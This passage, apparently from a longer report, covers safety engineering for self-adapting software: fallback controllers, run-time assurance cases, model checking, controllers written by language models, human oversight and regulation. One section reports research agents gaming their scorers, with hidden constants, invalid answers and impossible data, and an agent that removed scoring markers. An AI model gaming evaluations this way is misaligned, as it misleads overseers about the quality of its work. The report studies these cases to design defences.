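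On a busy day, when servers take two minutes to start, the right margin is 27 servers. A check that still uses 15 will act too late, even though the simple controller and the comparison code are both correct. For an aircraft, the calculation would have to include disturbances and how fast the control surfaces can move, a limit the X-15's controller reached in the last seconds of flight.

The University of Illinois slides model reliability as e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate and t is the length of the mission. At one failure per 1,000 hours, a complex controller has about a 1% chance of failing in ten hours. If the check hands control to the simple controller in time for 99 out of 100 failures, and the simple controller never fails, the chance of disaster drops to 0.01%. If the switching boundary is in the wrong place and half the handovers come too late, the chance is 0.5%, so proving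 the simple controller correct is of little use unless the handover is also reliable.

Simplex began as a way to modify control software safely while the system runs, as Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) described in *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*. Crenshaw (2008) argued in a doctoral dissertation that it applies to any two algorithms when a designer wants the safety of one and the features of the other.

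This design needs a second controller that is always ready, and it loses some performance near the edge. The web service's operator, for instance, has to pay for 15 servers that the service may not need. Engineers also need a rule for returning control to the complex controller, or the two controllers may keep replacing each other. If the program modifies itself, the check, the simple controller and the figures used to set the edge must all be kept where the program can't change them.

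Simplex can contain an unstable loop, because the simple controller takes over before the swings become dangerous. Swings too small to trigger the switch can continue. Simplex can also contain the effects of code that nobody understands, but it doesn't make that code easier to understand. It may even cause commitments to conflict. If the simple controller starts every reserve server, responses stay fast but the system exceeds its agreed budget.

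De Lemos and colleagues describe a related approach: checking a whole set of acceptable behaviours before release. At run time, the program only has to check that its next change stays within that set.

### Assurance cases completed at run time

Regulators in fields such as nuclear energy and air traffic control often require an assurance case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe for a particular use. For an adaptive system, some of the evidence doesn't exist before release. Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues developed a method called ENTRUST that leaves placeholders for this evidence in the argument and fills them in after every adaptation.

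Before release, engineers model the adaptation logic and check it with UPPAAL, a model checker for real-time systems. They show, for example, that the logic can't deadlock and that it switches to a fail-safe configuration if it doesn't find a better one in time. While the system runs, it uses PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to analyze the alternative configurations, and adds the results to the assurance argument.

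ENTRUST was tested on two systems, one of which was an underwater vehicle with three sensors. The vehicle had to take at least 20 accurate measurements in every 10 metres and use no more than 120 joules to take them. In one simulated failure, sensor 3 dropped from four measurements a second to one. With its original configuration, the vehicle would then have taken only 13 accurate measurements per 10 metres. ENTRUST compared 147 combinations of sensors and speeds, then replaced sensor 3 with sensor 1 and raised the speed from 2.8 to 3.2 metres a second.

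The other system traded foreign currency and could choose between two suppliers for each of six services.

| | Underwater vehicle | Currency trading |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations | 147 | 64 |
| Time to check one | under 10 ms | under 30 ms |
| Time to check all after a change | under 1.5 s | under 2 s |
| Fail-safe if no solution within 2 s | stop the vehicle | place no order |

The checks before release took at most 12 minutes for each property. The computation needed at run time grows exponentially with the size of the system, so Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues consider their version suitable for up to hundreds of configurations. Five suppliers for each of the six services would give 15,625 configurations. At 30 milliseconds each, checking them all would take nearly eight minutes. Storing earlier results and checking likely configurations in advance can speed up the choice of configuration,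 and made it more than ten times faster in many tests on a similar vehicle.

Transitions need attention too. The vehicle switched sensor 1 on before it switched sensor 3 off, so all three sensors were briefly active. At normal measurement rates, keeping all three on would break the energy limit. A brief overlap is probably harmless for a vehicle, but during a similar overlap in the currency system, two suppliers might receive the same order.

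In tests using simulated changes and prototype systems, Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues found that ENTRUST chose a valid configuration whenever one existed and the fail-safe one otherwise. ENTRUST assumes that the controlled system and its requirements are correct, and no regulator has judged the resulting assurance cases.

ENTRUST keeps every version of the argument with its evidence, so engineers can see the measurements behind each change, which were part of what they lacked in the billing example. But the system chooses only among options that its developers supplied, so the argument never has to cover code that the system wrote itself. ENTRUST can handle conflicting requirements within one controller by weighing them in a cost function, but it has no method for handling a second controller with its own cost function.

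### Checking every order of events

Faults between components often depend on timing, which makes them hard to find by testing. A model checker can instead explore every order of events in a model of the design. It starts from the initial state, tries each action that any component could take next, and records every new state it reaches. It continues until it finds a forbidden state or has no new states left to explore. A deadlock, such as the one between the release agent and the database agent, appears as a state in which no component can act.

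Three plans are enough to reproduce the race condition that emptied DynamoDB's address record, if each enactor, after installing a plan, deletes any that are at least two versions older. Enactor A checks plan 1, enactor B checks and installs plan 3, A installs plan 1, and B deletes it. Random tests rarely produce this order, but a model checker will find it by searching every order the model allows. If the model treats A's check and installation as a single action, however, nothing can happen between them, and the checker will miss the fault.

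Even a simple model can have millions of states. Suppose each enactor can be at any of six stages and hold any of ten plans, which gives it 60 possible states. Three enactors have 216,000 combinations. The address record can contain any of the ten plans or nothing, which multiplies the total by 11, to about 2.4 million. A fourth enactor raises it to about 143 million. Many of these states may be unreachable, but this growth is why de Lemos and colleagues say model checking works in practice only on a simplified version of an adaptive system or on one of its components.

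After the October 2025 outage, Amazon's engineers found that the design was correct but the code had departed from it. Rechecking the design before each release would therefore not have prevented the outage. The engineers would also have needed to check that the code still followed the design, for instance by comparing the order of events in its logs with the orders the design allows.

*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at AWS and three other institutions, models overload caused by retried requests. It describes a service using only two numbers, the requests in its queue and the failed requests waiting for a retry. The model gives the rate at which each number rises or falls, and a diagram shows the most likely direction of change from every state.

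In the main example, a server can handle ten requests a second and receives 9.5. Clients wait nine seconds for an answer and retry up to three times. After a 200-second burst of 20 requests a second, the queue was still full ten minutes later. The arrows in the diagram show that a short queue tends to empty, but that somewhere between 65 and 100 waiting requests it starts tending to fill instead. In a simulation, limiting new requests to eight a second quickly restored the service. The worst-case rule from Huang and colleagues would have required a limit below 2.5, so the detailed model allows a much milder remedy but gives a weaker guarantee.

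The diagram takes milliseconds to produce. Calculating recovery times takes a few hours for the largest models, compared with a day or more for a single load test. Alvaro and colleagues applied the method at a large cloud company and found that models of three or fewer servers and queues could reproduce many of the problems. They had to adjust the model to match short simulations, because its predictions could otherwise be far from the simulated behaviour, and they still use simulation and load tests to confirm its predictions.

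Exhaustive checking suits conflicting commitments best, because it examines the combined result of the agents' actions, which each agent does not take into account. The queue model applies to control loops that amplify their own errors, but only in services that answer requests. Neither method covers a component that rewrites itself after the check, because the model would then describe code that no longer runs.

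### Controllers written by language models

A language model is too large for any of these methods to check exhaustively. Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* by having the model write a controller and then checking only the controller.

In the main test, a simulated robot has to visit three goals in order while avoiding a moving obstacle. Each move goes in the intended direction 70% of the time and otherwise slips to one side or the other. The controller is an ordered list of rules. One rule allows any move that brings the robot closer to its goal without risking a slip into the obstacle's path.

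Before each run on a new map, PRISM calculates the worst result that the current list of rules allows. If the list passes, the system keeps it. Otherwise the system tries the lists in its library, and asks the language model for a new one only if they all fail. The model also uses PRISM's results to correct its rules. An early list had only a 0.187 probability of avoiding the obstacle on the way to the first goal, below the required 0.7. The feedback identified the rule and the position responsible, and the model added a condition that excluded risky moves.

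The table shows the share of test maps on which each type of controller met all the requirements. Most of these maps were larger than those used to write or train the controllers.

| Controller | Random maps | Maps with a set pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Rules by Claude Haiku 5.5 | 91.3% | 89.4% |
| Rules by GPT-6 Luna | 84.9% | 68.1% |
| Rules by Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.1% | 94.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 77.0% | 60.2% |

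If a controller fails the check on a map, the system doesn't use it there, so the failure does not endanger the robot. If the system can't find another controller, it postpones the run. In a version of Pac-Man, no controller passed for games longer than 20 steps, and all 13 attempts to generate a new one during operation failed. The longer games were a hard test. At 50 steps, even the best possible strategy would have met the limit with less than one percentage point to spare.

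A controller that passes verification is only as safe as the requirements it was checked against. These requirements allow the robot to hit the obstacle in up to 30% of runs on the way to each goal, which would be unacceptable in a real building. Stricter requirements would probably lower the percentages in the table.

Checking a stored list took a median of 2.7 seconds, while generating a new one took 808 seconds. On the robot's maps, calculating a strategy for a single map with PRISM took 15 to 103 times as long as checking a stored list. A new list therefore saves time only once the system has used it on about nine maps of 10 × 10 squares or three of 14 × 14. Restricting the controller's choices also made larger checks possible. PRISM could not build the full model for Pac-Man games of 100 steps, but it could check the 14.1 million states that remained under the rules.

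Of these methods, this one helps most with code that nobody can debug. The lists averaged between 17 and 46 rules, depending on the test, while decision trees trained for the same tasks had between 256 and 36,031 nodes. An engineer can read a list that short, and the system checks each list before using it. The web service could use the same approach for its scaling rules, but 808 seconds is about 54 passes of its 15-second loop, so it would need a stored list or a simple controller to use while it waits.

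The guarantee also depends on the obstacle following a fixed route. If the obstacle were another robot with its own rules, the model would have to include both robots and every way they could affect each other. Where the other robot's rules are unknown, engineers can assume the worst possible behaviour. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes work that does this for cloud systems by treating their surroundings as an opponent in a game. A controller that passes such a check is safe against any behaviour the game allows, but it may perform much worse because it guards against behaviour that never occurs.

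## Rules for developing and operating adaptive software

Formal verification is still rare in industry. In *Self-Adaptation in Industry*, Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2022) asked practitioners how they ensure they can trust their adaptive systems. The 91 who gave usable answers named 152 techniques. They mentioned extensive testing 58 times, run-time monitoring and alerts 27 times, and human supervision 22 times. They mentioned verification only three times, and at least one of those answers meant checking by people.

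### What practitioners report

Between November 2020 and July 2022, Weyns and colleagues invited 355 practitioners, mainly from their own professional networks. Of the 184 who replied, 100 had worked on a concrete adaptive system, most often one that adds and removes servers or tunes its own settings. The sample was not random, and the researchers acknowledge that people in their networks may use adaptation more than most.

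About half of the 100 respondents said they faced risks at least sometimes. The risk they named most often was faulty function, with only seven of 66 mentions. Hard-to-predict surroundings had six, and worse performance and higher costs had five each, so a slightly different sample could easily change the order.

All three failures in the web service appear in the answers, though not often. Three mentions concerned systems that were hard to understand or repair. One respondent described oscillations that never settle, and another warned that a series of acceptable automatic actions can cause "outages worse than the root cause".

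Respondents most often dealt with these risks through extensive testing (15 of 52 classified answers) and careful design (eight). Six answers mentioned run-time monitoring, two mentioned gradual release or rollback, and two mentioned limits on what the system may do. These counts don't measure how well the practices work.

The survey ended before language-model agents were in common use. The nearest thing to a successor is a 2025 study in which Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners who work with such agents. According to *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), they found that 68% of production agents take at most ten steps before a human has to intervene, and that 74% depend mainly on human evaluation. Models have improved considerably since then, so companies may now allow agents more steps.

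### An evaluation the agent cannot edit

A program that can edit its own evaluation can raise its score without doing better work. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent designed to prevent this. The agent searches for solutions to problems whose answers a program can check, and it can propose changes to itself.

Ganesan, an independent researcher, divided the system into two parts. The system may edit the "genome", which contains the prompts, tools, stored advice and the procedure for proposing changes. The "kernel" contains the scorers (programs that grade the system's work), the hidden tests, the version history and the spending limits, and no agent can write to it. The kernel also keeps its own record of what each agent ran. This guards against what happened in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where an agent removed the markers that its scoring relied on.

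Each proposed change to the genome has to pass several checks:

1. It may alter at most 12 files, all of them in the genome.
2. The new version may not score more than 0.03 below the current one on either of two groups of test tasks, one of which the system keeps for this final check.
3. It may cost at most 1.5 times as much to run.
4. If its score rises by more than 0.3, it waits for a human to review it.

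Only one self-written change reached these checks in the reported work. It added four pieces of advice, such as not repeating searches covered by earlier notes. The score rose from 0.927 to 0.944 on the first group of tasks and stayed at 1.000 on the second, but the cost doubled, so the kernel rejected the change. Ganesan concludes that there is no evidence yet that the system improves itself. One rejection based on cost also can't show how well the checks distinguish good changes from bad ones.

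### Four scorers that agents gamed

The agents could not edit their scorers, but on four occasions they found ways to score well without doing what Ganesan wanted.

| Task | What the agents submitted | How Ganesan corrected the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Build the smallest neural network that adds two ten-digit numbers | A network with "one parameter", made by rewriting the other four as fixed constants | Count such constants as parameters |
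| Find a larger quantum error-correcting code | An invalid code, which earned 0.813 in partial credit, while the best valid one earned 0.80 | Give partial credit only for much closer attempts |
| Find new objects in measurements of stars' brightness | Dips of 500% to 1,200%, although a star cannot lose more than 100% of its light | Add physical limits and further tests |
| The same search, with the corrected scorer | 240 single dips and 39 pairs, which earned credit without a cap | Cap the credit and require at least three dips for a planet |

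In two of the four cases, the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One listed the constants as a risk for reviewers, and another explained in its notebook that uncapped events would earn extra credit. Ganesan recommends reading such notes as an easy way to detect gaming, though this works only if the agent writes down its plan.

Ganesan credits hidden test data and scorers tested on known right and wrong answers as defences. The four cases support testing the scorers more strongly than hiding the data. Hidden addition problems would not have exposed the "one-parameter" network, because it still added correctly. In the search for dips, the agents' catalogue scored 77.5 on the hidden data, and the score fell to 21.75 only after Ganesan corrected the scorer.

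Of 104 recorded runs, 39 improved on their starting solution, but in eight of those, some or all of the gain came from a faulty scorer.

Locking the evaluation can also preserve a mistake. In one run, an agent wrote its own task, which was to sort 31 numbers using as few comparisons as possible. The scorer gave 1.0 to a method with 186 comparisons and 0.455 to the record of 180, and would have given 0.364 to a new record of 179. The scorer correctly rejected all 23 invalid solutions that another agent tried, but nobody checked whether better solutions scored higher. Comparing the scores of two known solutions would have revealed the error.

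The same kind of audit did prevent a false discovery in another run. The task's stated record was 215, but the auditor found a published solution of 223 before the search began.

### History, staged release and rollback

A useful version history includes the version of the scorer used to evaluate each change, along with the code and measurements that were missing in the billing example. Without the scorer's version, engineers could compare scores that mean different things. For example, the score for the catalogue of dips on the public data fell from 94.5 to 30.5 when Ganesan corrected the scorer, although the catalogue had not changed.

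The history should also include changes made by people. Ganesan replaced the Infinity Machine's search strategies by hand when they were not working, and several of its better results followed. A history that included only the system's own changes would make its operator's improvements look like the system's work.

In a staged release, a new version first handles a small share of the work. One respondent to the industry survey sent new versions 10% of the traffic, then 20%, and so on. A trial is more likely to reveal a fault if it covers more cases. If a rewritten billing routine gets one bill in 1,000 wrong, a trial of 500 bills has a 61% chance of containing no errors, while a trial of 3,000 has a 5% chance. Timing also matters, since the billing program that crashed after midnight would have passed a trial that ended in the evening.

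Rollback restores the earlier code, but it can't recall bills that customers have received. It also has to cover everything the program has changed, including its memory and tools. In the Infinity Machine, Ganesan never had to roll back a self-written change because none went into use. The case for these rules therefore rests mostly on engineering judgement, although the experiments with tainted benchmarks showed that a complete history is useful for finding a harmful edit.

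Human review of large gains is sensible because a sudden jump may come from a faulty scorer. But a threshold of 0.3 would miss small exploits such as the invalid quantum code, which beat the valid one by 0.013. It also would not trigger review of any further change to the current version of the Infinity Machine, which already scores 0.927 and 1.000 and so can gain at most 0.073 before reaching the maximum score of 1. A better threshold would depend on how much scores vary when the same version repeats the same tasks, but Ganesan ran each test task only once.

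### Limits on the size and speed of changes

Engineers can limit the size of each correction a feedback loop makes without a full model of the loop. In the earlier server example with a gain of 0.8 and a delay of two steps, an initial shortage of 100 servers grew to 455 by step 20. If the loop may add or remove at most 20 servers per step, it is still unstable, but it settles into a regular swing between 36 servers too few and 36 too many.

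The same limit also slows a loop that works well. When there is no delay, the loop reduces the shortage to less than one server in three steps without the limit and in six steps with it.

After its October 2025 outage, AWS announced a similar limit on how much capacity failed health checks can remove. It has not published the size of the limit or any results.

Suppose health checks report that 60 of a service's 100 servers have failed, and the load balancer may remove only ten immediately and ten more every ten minutes. This limit gives engineers 50 minutes to intervene before all 60 servers are removed if the reports are wrong. The drawback is that some customers will keep reaching broken servers during that time if the reports are right.

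AWS's emergency limits during the outage had a similar drawback. They helped the system recover but also led AWS to refuse legitimate requests to start virtual machines, and engineers did not lift the last restrictions until 1:50 p.m. In Lambda, which runs short programs for customers, engineers held back background work so that requests with someone waiting for an answer could go first. AWS also plans to adjust one of its limits to the length of the queue, which should block fewer requests in quiet periods than a fixed limit would.

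Trading halts are stronger limits because they stop activity altogether. The E-mini's five-second pause on 6 May 2010 came just before prices recovered, but one case can't show how much the pause contributed. US regulators later introduced price bands for individual shares, with a pause if trading cannot continue within them. The whole stock market now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% before late afternoon.

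Trading halts give people time to check prices and place new orders, but they also interrupt the supply of current prices. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges had more than a thousand halts, many of them in funds that hold shares. When trading in some of those shares also stopped, the funds became harder to value. Rules for halts have more real-world evidence behind them than most rules for adaptive software, but that evidence is mixed.

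### One owner for each resource

A common rule for agents with conflicting commitments is to allow only one component to change each resource. In the web service, the speed and budget agents would send requests to a single scaling controller, and access permissions would prevent them from starting or stopping servers themselves.

The owner acts as an arbiter, so it needs a rule for choosing between the two commitments. It also needs to check that each request is still current, which the lock in the AWS outage did not do.

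Developers also have to find the conflicts before the agents do. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a method for this called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Many older methods start with a component that fails and trace the consequences. STPA also looks for accidents in which every component works as designed. It has four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them.
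2. Draw the control structure, showing which person or program can give commands to which part of the system, and what information comes back.
3. For each command, ask when it would be hazardous to give it, to omit it, to give it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or to continue it for too long or stop it too soon.
4. Work out how each of these hazardous commands could come about.

For the web service, the diagram would show two agents controlling the same servers. The analyst would then look for a situation where both have good reason to act. In heavy traffic, "start ten servers" is correct for one agent and "stop ten servers" is correct for the other. The analyst can find this contradiction before either agent has run.

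The analysis depends on a complete diagram. Developers of the web service might leave out a second scaling loop run by another team, and an agent that writes itself a new tool adds a command missing from the diagram. Comparisons of STPA with older methods tend to count the hazards each method finds rather than the accidents it prevents. The rule of giving each resource one owner also rests largely on judgement, although the failures of systems with several owners are good evidence of the problem.

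### Approving changes in advance

Regulators normally approve a particular version of a product. Requiring a new approval for every later change would make adaptive software impractical, but approving all future changes in advance would make the first review almost meaningless. Regulators of medical devices and AI systems have looked for an approach between these two.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a medical device together with a predetermined change control plan, an option Congress wrote into law in December 2022. For AI software, the manufacturer describes the planned changes, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. A plan might allow a program that detects irregular heartbeats to learn from new recordings, as long as it still passes a fixed test. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without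 a new application, but a significant change outside the plan still needs one.

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk AI systems. Under Article 43, a substantially modified system must be reassessed for compliance with the law. For a system that keeps learning in use, a change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider specified it at the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation.

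A system that continues to learn can also reinforce its own biases if its earlier decisions have influenced the data it learns from. Article 15 requires providers to eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. The article calls this a feedback loop, although the system need not compare a result with a target. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had moved the start of the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

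Aviation authorities are more restrictive. To certify aircraft software, developers trace each requirement to fixed code and tests, so when the code changes, they have to check the affected parts again. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that stop learning before approval, but not models that continue to learn in flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap also separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed, from "learning" AI, which changes in use. A controller that adjusts its gains within set limits is a simpler case because its code stays the same, but engineers still have to show that it is safe as the gains change.

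All these arrangements suit changes that developers can describe beforehand. If a web service generates a new billing method itself, its developers have no such description to submit. The rules are too new for anyone to know whether advance approval makes products safer, so they mainly reflect which changes regulators think they can assess.

### Slower repairs and overloaded reviewers

Each check delays good changes as well as bad ones. Testing the Infinity Machine's four pieces of advice took 57 minutes, which is reasonable for a research agent but too slow for a service during an outage. After its outage, AWS switched off the faulty DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the race condition. This prevented a repeat but also disabled the software that normally adds new capacity and handles hardware failures.

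Human review takes time that organisations may not have. If a web service rewrites itself every hour and each review takes 30 minutes, reviewers need 12 hours a day for that one service. Oversight also involves more than reading the finished code. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who use software agents. Besides reviewing the results, these developers set controls beforehand, planned the work with the agent and watched the agent while it ran.

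*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that humans cannot approve every action in a long run, and recommends matching review to an action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility. In the web service, starting one extra server might need no approval, while deleting customer records always would. But reversibility can be hard to judge in advance. The AWS clean-up, for example, deleted an old plan that was unexpectedly in use.

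Requiring approval doesn't guarantee a careful review. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that if a record contains only "accept" or "reject", nobody can tell whether the reviewer considered an approval carefully. An organisation could test this by occasionally inserting a known fault and recording how often reviewers catch it. These tests add to the reviewers' workload, but without them a long list of approvals is weak evidence that anyone would have noticed a problem.

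The Singapore recommendations also allow an agent to earn more freedom through reliable work. This requires a long record, because after 100 independent actions without a fault, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. If the agent then rewrites itself, those 100 actions are evidence about its previous version.
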